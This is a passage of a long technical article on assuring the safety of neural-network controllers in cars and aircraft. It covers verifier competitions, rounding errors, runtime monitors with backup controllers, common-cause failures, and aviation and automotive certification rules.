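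The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong. Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer rules, compared with the winner's 123, and received full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its result on these rules deserves caution.

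The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no answer that the organisers marked wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Engineers relying on such a program would want more than a good score. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce proofs that other software could check.

### The network on paper and the network on board

Computers round numbers, but most verifiers analyse a network as if the arithmetic were exact. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting first gives 1. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the result, and a processor that does many calculations in parallel may use a different order each time.

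Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Ordinary networks are not built to do this, and rounding usually changes their output only slightly. Even so, a proof that y is never negative may not hold on the real machine if y can come very close to zero.

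The competition's results for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, show how narrow the margins can be. In a set of 50 problems, the winner claimed 34 proofs, while two other verifiers each reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one problem had both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because of their rule for near misses. A claimed counterexample that falls short of violating the condition being checked by no more than 0.0001 earns full marks but doesn't count against a verifier that claims a proof.

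Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a stricter rule, such as y ≥ 0.01, and showing that rounding errors on the actual computer always add up to less than 0.01. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. Engineers can also verify the program that runs the network instead of the idealised formula. But according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers for ordinary software do not scale well to large networks. Katz and colleagues monitored rounding errors in Reluplex's own calculations but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

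### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of numbers. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, so to prove that it never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a formal definition of which images contain one. Nobody has written such a definition, and if someone did, it could be used as the detector. Zheng and colleagues make the more general point that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels.

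Researchers usually prove something weaker, which is that the network's answer for a photograph labelled by a person stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. In the vision-transformer problems, the permitted change was 1/255 of the brightness scale, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A pedestrian taking one pace changes the picture far more. Another set of problems covers camera movements, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. These proofs also apply only to the labelled photographs, which won't include the pedestrians a vehicle later meets.

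A more ambitious approach, used for the taxiing controller in the competition, is to have a second network generate the images. The generator draws the runway view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every image the generator could draw for a range of positions. But the proof doesn't cover anything the generator never draws. That might include the aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted NASA's simulated taxiing system.

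In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues wrote that complete verification of realistic learned pipelines "remains out of reach". They use "pipeline" to mean everything from the sensors, through the networks that interpret the scene and plan, to the vehicle's movements. The group's 14 members include one of the competition's organisers, so they are aware of recent progress. They accept that verifiers can already handle some networks of the size that vehicles use for control and perception. However, the very large models that developers are now adding are too big to analyse, and their tasks are too open-ended to specify.

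The group would focus proofs on parts whose correct behaviour engineers can define, and use runtime assurance to limit what the other parts can do. That seems right. A collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs is worth trying to verify directly, but a car that drives by camera will need an independent safety layer for the foreseeable future.

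## How is the safety layer itself verified?

Because proofs about neural networks cover so little of what a camera-driven car does, the car's safety depends on a layer that could have faults of its own. The claim that this layer works combines five smaller claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't support the others. The broken-down lorry shows how each could fail:

| Claim | How it could fail | Main evidence |
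|---|---|---|
| The envelope is right | The road is wet, so the car needs more room than the engineers calculated | Proof from a model of the car, and brake tests |
| The monitor detects a violation in time | The kernel checks too rarely and brakes late | Proof that allows for the time between checks |
| The backup recovers from every state in which it may take over | At high speed, the backup brakes too weakly | Proof about the backup controller |
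| No command bypasses the layer | An update gives the learned driver direct access to the brakes | Inspection of every connection, and attack tests |
| The hardware meets its deadlines | Another program delays the kernel by 0.3 seconds | Timing analysis and measurement |

Engineers can prove the first three claims mathematically if they accept a model of the vehicle. The other two depend on the actual computer.

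### Proving that the backup works

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a particular controller safe. It is negative in every unsafe state, and it can't fall from positive to negative while that controller is running. A vehicle that starts with a positive value therefore never becomes unsafe, and engineers don't have to calculate every path it could take. The control barrier function in a safety filter is closely related, but it only requires that some safe command exists, whereas a certificate covers the commands the backup controller actually gives.

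Suppose a car's backup controller brakes at 6 m/s² without delay. Let h = d − v²/12, where d is the distance to a stationary obstacle and v is the car's speed, so h is the distance that would remain after a full stop. While the backup controller brakes, dh/dt = −v + (v/6) × 6 = 0, so h stays constant. If h starts positive, the car never reaches the obstacle.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to switch to the backup. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule automatically from the certificate, in a design called Barrier-based Simplex. At each check, the monitor estimates what h will be one period later under the learned controller's command, using a Taylor expansion, a formula built from h's current value and rates of change. It then subtracts the largest possible error from the estimate and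 switches to the backup unless the result is positive.

If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the learned driver proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², h would fall at 26.7 metres per second. With ten checks a second, h would fall by 2.67 metres before the next check, and this estimate could be wrong by at most 0.013 metres. The monitor must therefore switch when h reaches 2.68 metres, which happens when the obstacle is 36.0 metres away. If the learned driver only held its speed, the monitor could wait until the obstacle was 35.3 metres away. The error limit applies only within a stated range of speeds and positions, so the monitor also switches if the car could leave that range before the next check.

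Damare and colleagues prove that this rule keeps a system safe if it starts in a state from which the backup can recover. The proof assumes that the equations describing the system and the monitor's reading of its state are both correct. They tested the rule on a simulated local power grid in which a neural network controlled the voltage. A later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows the equations to be approximate, provided engineers can put an upper limit on the error. Cars would need this because their grip on the road varies.

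Finding h for the car took only school algebra, but most systems need software for this. One method works only if polynomials describe the motion. Another trains a small neural network as the certificate, then uses a solver to check it. If the check fails, the solver's output guides further training. This method is sound because the proof depends only on the solver's check.

A certificate doesn't show how quickly the backup corrects a deviation. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, say that existing backup designs ignore recovery deadlines. Their method makes any deviation shrink exponentially, fast enough to meet a chosen deadline. For example, to cut a 1-metre deviation to 2 centimetres in 2 seconds, the decay rate must be ln 50 ÷ 2, or about 2 per second. Their models approximate the motion near one operating point,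 so they may be least accurate for large deviations, when the backup matters most.

### Letting a computer check the proof

People make mistakes in long proofs. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, therefore used PVS, a program that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows logically from earlier ones. The NASA team proved a general rule for Simplex that treats the learned controller as a black box. To apply it to a particular aircraft, engineers must prove three things:

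1. The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition is true.
2. While the learned controller flies, the aircraft stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition is true.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

In one example, a drone must stay more than D metres behind another. Both fly between a minimum and a maximum speed that differ by w, and the backup slows the follower at a rate A. In the worst case, the leader flies at the minimum speed while the follower flies at the maximum until the next check, τ seconds later. The follower therefore needs a gap of more than

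D + wτ + w²/(2A).

If w is 10 m/s, A is 5 m/s² and τ is 0.5 s, this comes to D + 15 metres. The formula in the NASA paper gives only D + 9.4 metres, although braking alone takes 10. It also gives a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often, which can't be right. The formula is presumably misprinted, since PVS should have rejected a proof based on it. NASA publishes the machine-checked files separately, and those are a better source for engineers to work from.

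The proof also showed that the time between checks must be no longer than w/A, the time the follower takes to brake from the maximum speed to the minimum (2 seconds here).

In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace, and the backup takes over in a ring around the edge. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft covers between checks plus the diameter of its turning circle. An aircraft flying at 28 metres per second, turning at 0.2 radians (11 degrees) per second and checked once a second needs a ring 28 + 280 = 308 metres wide.

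These proofs require the neural network only to keep the aircraft within the stated speed limits. They also assume accurate measurements, and the airspace example ignores height. A gust that pushed an aircraft above its assumed maximum speed would invalidate the guarantee.

### When the model leaves out wheel slip

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a proof leaves out tyre slip, which makes a car's motion harder to model. The work started from an earlier proof in KeYmaera X, the program that confirmed part of RSS. The earlier proof shows that a car whose commands meet certain conditions can reach the next waypoint on its path at an acceptable speed. A tool called ModelPlex turned those conditions into a monitor. The difficult reasoning is done in advance, so the monitor only has to do quick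 arithmetic during the drive.

In a racing simulator, a neural network drove well around an L-shaped track, but the monitor raised alarms because its rules did not account for wheel slip or gentle steering corrections. The team added a second monitor, which looks ahead much as the one on Musau's racing car did. The backup takes over only if the car could soon hit something or leave the track.

The second monitor raised no alarms on the L-shaped track. On two tracks with unfamiliar bends, the network alone drove the car off the road, but the combined system kept it on the track.

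The second monitor gives a weaker guarantee because it checks only a short time ahead, though it uses a more realistic model of the car. The original proof covers unlimited time for a simplified car. The backup steers towards a safe state that the computer finds by trying a sample of commands, and Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation because the search could fail. ModelPlex can produce another monitor that checks whether the car is moving as the model predicts, which might reveal a slippery road. The team didn't use it in this study and instead assumed that the model was nearly accurate.

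### From the proof to the program

A correct safety rule can still fail if the program that applies it has a bug. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) distinguish validation, which checks that a monitor has the right rules, from verification, which checks that its code follows them. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, verifies monitors written in Copilot, a language NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers.

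Copilot translates each monitor into C. CopilotVerifier then proves that, for any series of inputs, the C version raises the same alarms at the same steps as the original. The team built the verifier in just under a year and found several bugs in Copilot's translator, including memory errors. In one case, a function that should have returned 0 for an input of 0 returned 1 in the C version. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs.

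A monitor can pass CopilotVerifier's check and still be unsafe. Suppose the monitor smooths noise by averaging the last five distance readings, at ten readings a second. The average is 0.2 seconds out of date, so a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second appears to have 4 metres more room than it does. CopilotVerifier would still confirm that the C code calculates this average correctly.

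In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues unintentionally illustrate both problems. They present a monitor for a system that helps air taxis avoid other aircraft. One requirement is that, beyond 14 nautical miles, the error in another aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8 degrees. The published rule has the comparison backwards, so the alarm would go off when the error was acceptable. The code also lacks a pair of brackets, so at 14 nautical miles it gives −1.55 instead of the intended 0.0145 radians (0.83 degrees). These may be slips in preparing the paper, but in a real monitor either could hide a dangerous error.

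### Keeping Linux away from the motors

Neural networks typically run on frameworks such as PyTorch, under a feature-rich operating system such as Linux, according to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks contain large amounts of third-party code not written to safety standards. The processors that speed up the networks are built for good average speed, so some answers arrive late. A safety layer that shared this system could crash or stall along with the network.

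A second computer would solve this but add size, weight and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues instead used one chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs separate operating systems and gives each its own processors and memory. The network runs in one system, while the monitor and the backup run in another, which alone controls the motors. The network can only write its proposed command to a shared message area, so it cannot bypass the monitor.

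The team first tested this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. When they pushed the rod, the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod before the network resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, within the 4 available. By the rule of three, this shows only with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of exchanges run late, which at 250 exchanges a second could still mean a late one about every 13 seconds.

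A late answer from the network isn't dangerous in itself, because the monitor detects the missing message and can use the backup. The safety-side steps that the team timed took less than 13 microseconds in total, even at their slowest. But measurements can't establish the longest time the chip could ever take, so a guarantee would require a separate analysis of that limit.

The pendulum's monitor was also simplified because computing time was limited. It checked only the rod's current position, when it should have checked the position at the next step. Nesti and colleagues considered their estimate of the recoverable region cautious enough to make up for this, and the simplification caused no failure in their tests.

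They then tested a small wheeled rover in a corridor. The safety layer limited its speed near obstacles and stopped it if one came too close. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The layer slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor.

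However, the rover's protection partly depended on the network behaving as expected. The team kept the side safety margins small to avoid needless stops in the narrow corridor, and justified this partly by the network's 1-metre-per-second limit, which the simulated attack removed. The network and the safety layer also used the same lidar, and the study did not cover sensor faults. Three of the seven authors report a stake in the company that makes the hypervisor, so independent tests would be useful.

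### Causing faults on purpose

The push, the box and the attack are simple examples of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how the safety layer responds. Jäger's team did the same when it reversed the delivery robot's steering. Thorough testing would target all five claims. Engineers could freeze a sensor, delay messages, corrupt memory, cut the power to one side or have an outside program try to command the brakes directly.

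Fault-injection tests can measure how often the monitor misses a fault. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, engineers must inject about 3,000 faults without a miss. The result holds only for the mix of faults they chose, and they can't deliberately inject a fault that nobody has thought of.

Engineers can identify needless interventions by replaying each takeover in a simulator with the learned controller left in charge. If nothing dangerous happens, the takeover was probably needless. For the electricity network, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* reports that the monitor overruled unsafe controllers, on average, only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. This shows that the monitor didn't act much too early, but not how often it would interrupt a good controller,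 which takes many hours of ordinary operation to measure.

### When one cause disables both

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in a thousand. If the monitor's misses are independent of the component's failures, dangerous failures go undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of the learned component's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both lose power. If λ is the component's failure rate, m the fraction of failures that a working monitor misses and β the fraction that disable both, the combined rate is

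λ[β + (1 − β)m].

This comes to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in about 200,000 hours, which is 51 times worse. A better monitor hardly helps:

| Failures that disable both | Rate per hour if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 | Rate per hour if it misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

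If this component fails once every 10,000 hours, meeting aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires that at most one in 100,000 of its failures also disables the monitor, even if the monitor is otherwise perfect. Showing this by observation would require about 300,000 component failures, none of which disabled the monitor. That would take 3 billion hours of operation, and the safety layer was supposed to avoid the need for such an impossibly long test.

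Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the two parts are independent. They list everything the parts share, such as sensors, power, processors, compilers and written requirements, and then remove or justify each item. For the rover, the list would include the lidar, the chip and the hypervisor. Synergistic Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, includes a chart of information flows that provides part of this analysis for data.

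A second copy of the same software adds little protection against software faults, as Britain's flight-planning failure showed. *GURU* (2026) notes that nuclear engineers' main common-cause concern with digital controls is faults shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. But different designs can still fail together if their teams work from the same wrong requirement.

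### Splitting an assurance level

Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for those whose failure would be minor. Torens and colleagues explain that developers may use lower levels for redundant parts if the parts are dissimilar and they address common-cause failures. They mention one design in which a level C monitor oversees two different level D components. The monitor must still meet the highest level the function requires, as under the ASTM standard.

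The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 allows similar splits, although its scale runs the other way, with D the most demanding level. Developers can divide a level D requirement into two level B requirements, or assign level D to the checker and no safety level to the component it checks. Both options require sufficient independence between the components.

Engineers disagree about when such a split is justified. Supporters argue that a learned component can't meet the top level anyway, and that certifying it more rigorously adds little if the checker and backup can keep the vehicle safe without it. The main objection is that an assurance level measures how carefully people developed something, not how often it fails, so developers can't multiply two middling levels together as if they were failure rates. This objection is strong against an equal split, in which neither part has top-level evidence,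 but much weaker when the checker meets the top level by itself.

Giving the learned component a low assurance level can also leave the monitor with too many failures to catch. If the component failed once in ten hours instead of once in 10,000, a monitor that missed one failure in a thousand would let a dangerous failure through about every 10,000 hours instead of every 10 million. Developers therefore need evidence of how often the learned component fails, even if it has no assurance level.

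The evidence required also depends on what the backup has to do. The traffic system that Torens and colleagues describe assists a pilot flying in clear weather, so it can withhold its advice when the monitor finds a problem. An automatic flight-control system can't just withhold its output, so its backup needs evidence as strong as the monitor's.

A split seems justified if the monitor and any backup the vehicle depends on both meet the full level, and the developer can account for everything they share with the learned component. An equal split between two parts that use the same lidar would not meet these conditions.

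## What must a developer show a regulator?

Where the law requires approval, a regulator must accept the argument for giving a learned component a low assurance level before the vehicle can enter service. The two main routes to approval are passing tests that the regulator has written in advance and presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most new rules for learned software combine the two.

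For the broken-down lorry, a prescribed test might put a lorry-sized target on a dry track and require the car to stop in front of it from 20 metres per second. The result is clear and lets the regulator compare cars, but the regulator can run only a limited number of tests. If a car passes 20 tests that are a fair sample of what it will meet on the road, the regulator can be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 14% of such situations. Manufacturers can also tune their cars to tests they know in advance.

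A regulator learns little about a car's safety layer by testing the whole car. If the learned driver brakes in time, the layer never has to act, so a car with a broken layer would pass too. The regulator would have to blind the learned driver first, as Bansal's team did in simulation.

A developer can base most of a safety case on the safety layer. The top claim might be that the car won't hit a stationary vehicle on a dry motorway. Supporting claims cover the envelope, monitor, backup, command path and hardware, each with its own evidence and assumptions. An assessor can then look for the weakest supporting claim.

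People may write a safety case to justify what they already believe, so its value depends on how well reviewers look for faults in it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

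### What Europe proposes for aircraft

On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, called Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They build on a scale from EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), which sorts systems by how much they leave to people:

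| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software only gathers and analyses information | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | A person, with the software's help | Suggesting a cruising altitude |
| 2 | The software may decide or act, under human oversight | Sending a clearance while a controller watches |
| 3 | The software, with little or no human intervention | Flying without a pilot |

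The proposal prepares for levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA bases the required assurance on both the level and the harm a failure could cause.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, bases it on a 2024 concept paper. That paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, set out its main objectives. A developer must:

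- show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate;
- test the network on data kept separate from its training data;
- put a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs;
- show that small changes in the input don't upset it; and
- show that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one that came out of training.

The third objective is easier to state than to meet. If a network makes errors on a fraction e of n independent test images, a standard result gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most

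e + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n).

With 10,000 test images and a 1% error rate on them, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 2.2%. Reducing the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million images. The limit also does not hold if real flights differ from the test data.

Covering the whole operational design domain is harder still. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking each. Five variables with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, but twelve variables give a trillion, which would take a computer about 32 years to check at a thousand a second.

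### Monitoring, fallback and the limits on learning

The proposal requires evidence after approval as well as before it. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to choose measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can use. The software must not learn while in service, so developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change.

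EASA relies partly on people for fallback. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says human oversight must include alerting, override and recovery, and warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's behaviour. A runtime monitor with a conventional backup controller is an obvious candidate.

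A developer who adds a safety layer must still carry out learning assurance. EASA will at first refuse learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It also won't lower a component's level just because the component is a small part of a larger system. A developer who wants a lower level because an independent layer contains the component's failures will have to show much more than that the layer exists.

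Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. Reinforcement learning is left to a later extension, so the proposal does not cover the network that Aziz and Wei trained with that method to keep air taxis apart.

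The consultation ran for three months, and the proposal has not yet become law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA told Halldale that this second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. Without that connection, the framework has no clear place in, for example, the rules for certifying an airliner. EASA's September 2026 paper still called the first notice a proposal and listed no second one among its recent work.

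EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and level 3, including operations in which no human is present. The paper is guidance, so developers can use it to prepare, but they don't yet have a finished rule to comply with.

In the meantime, EASA can use a special condition to set extra requirements for a novel feature in an individual project. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes one prompted by a developer who wanted to embed a deep neural network in a system up for certification.

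### When a table does the arguing

The hybrid of a neural network and a lookup table, described earlier for collision avoidance, shows how a safety layer can produce the evidence that a regulator wants. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built it for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the two simplified systems. They ran each network on every point in its table and stored the correct advice wherever the network got it wrong. (They call the result a Safety Net, which has nothing to do with the safety nets of air traffic control.)

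The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the stored corrections covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. It would fit in current aircraft computers, the latest of which have about 512 megabytes of memory.

Because the table is the specification, checking every entry tests every requirement it contains, which no sample of test flights could do. But the check covers only the points in the table, and an aircraft is nearly always between them. The earlier version of this design covered whole regions, but with the newer one the developer must also justify how the system handles inputs between points.

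EASA's cap on the assurance level for learned components is another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues note that wrong collision-avoidance advice could be catastrophic, so the real system may need a higher level than EASA will yet accept, however complete the evidence. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are also up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study.

### The missing standard and the American approach

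Aviation regulators normally accept an industry standard as a way of meeting their rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting one for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and to level C or below. This makes it narrower than EASA's proposal, which also covers unsupervised learning.

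The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target for publication. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027.

Ordinary software standards don't fill the gap. One of their usual checks is how much of the program the tests have run. But Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

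The FAA settles novel questions one project at a time, in documents called issue papers, rather than waiting for a complete set of rules. Collins Aerospace used this route for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed which evidence would count. This shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is an easy case because a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. For that reason, the function needed only level D, the lowest of the four levels.

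The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The agency separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning systems may adapt in ways that make them less safe than they were originally.

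The FAA also has doubts about the draft standard, because it concentrates on how developers build a network. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and its behaviour outside its operating conditions. Both kinds of evidence seem necessary, because a careful process can still produce a bad network and measurements can miss a gap that a review of the training data would reveal.

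Case-by-case approval lets projects start sooner, but each developer may have to negotiate from scratch. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan to improve the issue-paper process and create more stable policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that developers may otherwise have to certify the same system separately in the U.S. and Europe. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would pay for the second certification, but it would still duplicate work.

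### Cars: approval first or recall afterwards

European authorities approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, including driverless ones, against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. US regulators do, however, require proof of safety before an aircraft flies.

Those federal standards cover things like brakes and airbags, but not whether an automated system can drive. A company that fits its software to a car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval, although it must report certain crashes and may need a state permit. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require developers to have a safety case.

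The UN's text on automated driving systems combines the two routes. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June. Under that draft, the manufacturer must:

1. run a safety management system, which the authority audits;
2. present a safety case;
3. pass tests on a track and on public roads; and
4. monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems.

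The text has two versions, one for countries that approve cars before sale and one for countries where manufacturers certify their own. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but someone still has to define that in numbers, as with the braking figures in RSS.

China is writing mandatory national standards. Its industry ministry published a draft for driver-assistance systems in September 2025, which is planned to take effect in 2027. A second draft, from early 2026, covers self-driving cars and would require a safety case, tests and checks on the manufacturer.

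None of this settles how to judge the learned parts of a car. GlobalAutoRegs' working paper *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (May 2026) recommends requirements for datasets, test thresholds and evaluation throughout a vehicle's life, but these are still only recommendations.

### Four standards and one lorry

Car developers draw on several voluntary standards when they write a safety case. Each deals with a different reason why the car might hit the lorry:

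| Standard | Main question | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Does the system do what its specification says? | A wire breaks and the kernel can't apply the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Is that specification safe enough? | Everything works, but glare hides the lorry |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Can we trust the AI's decisions? | The training data had too few stationary lorries |
| UL 4600 | Is the whole safety case complete and convincing? | Nobody considered that the lorry might shed its load |

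The questions for the three ISO documents are based on a presentation by Critical Systems Labs, an engineering consultancy. ISO 26262 matters most for the safety layer's own hardware and software, because it sets their assurance levels. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions in which a system fails even though nothing is broken. A safety layer with its own sensors is one remedy for such failures.

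Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must build a safety argument for their own project, because the document sets no universal pass mark for AI. According to the passage that Critical Systems Labs quotes, it isn't possible to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Two companies could therefore follow the document and reach very different levels of safety.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is written around the safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that developers must address or justify not addressing, and it requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. Developers must also choose indicators that would show, in service, that part of the safety case was wrong. For example, if the safety case assumes that the backup takes over once in 10,000 miles but it takes over once in 1,000, the developer should reopen the safety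 case.

### How the AI Act's stop button reaches a cockpit

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This is simple for a system that sorts job applications, but interrupting one that flies an aircraft would have to mean ending the automation and handing control to a pilot or a backup controller.

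Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The Act exempts them from most of its provisions and amends the laws that already govern them, through Article 108 for aviation and Articles 107 and 109 for motor vehicles. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws for AI that performs a safety function, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. EASA's proposal is the first step for aviation. EASA plans to amend the rules for airworthiness, drones and air traffic management, among others.

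The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the amendments to the transport laws have applied since the summer of 2026. For high-risk AI in products that the Act covers directly, a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Any duty on a carmaker to fit a stop button depends instead on when the Commission adopts the new vehicle rules, and the Act sets no deadline for those or for the new aviation rules.

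"Take into account" also leaves room for judgement. The highest level on EASA's scale, 3B, covers decisions that humans can't override, according to a flight-school manager whom Halldale interviewed. It is hard to see how such a system could satisfy Article 14 as written, so the Commission would have to decide what replaces a human who can stop the system.

### Who should check, and how often?

Supporters of self-certification argue that a company knows its own system best and that regulators can't hire enough specialists to keep up. A company that certifies a dangerous car also faces recalls and lawsuits. While a safer car waits for approval, people die in crashes it might have prevented.

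The case against relying on a developer's own assessment rests on experience. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the flawed MCAS flight-control software was approved. Cruise filed a false report about its crash. A company under pressure to launch has an incentive to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour, and a recall comes only after something has gone wrong. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in aircraft and air traffic control must meet the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable.

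Independent assessment has weaknesses too. An assessor paid by the developer may hesitate to fail the developer, and has to rely largely on its data. But the assessor can demand figures on the safety layer's performance that companies rarely publish.

Reviewing a software update before release can catch a dangerous change, but it can also delay a safety improvement. Suppose a fleet averages two serious crashes a month and an update would halve that. During a three-month review, about three crashes would happen that the update would have prevented. But if the update doubled the rate instead, the company might not notice quickly, because a fleet that averages two crashes a month will have four or more in about one month in seven by chance. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, so a short list of intended changes doesn't show that the update is safe.

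UN Regulation 156 offers a compromise for cars. The authority approves the manufacturer's process for managing software updates, and the manufacturer must seek a new or extended approval when an update affects something the original approval covered. This saves a lot of paperwork, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement about which updates need approval.

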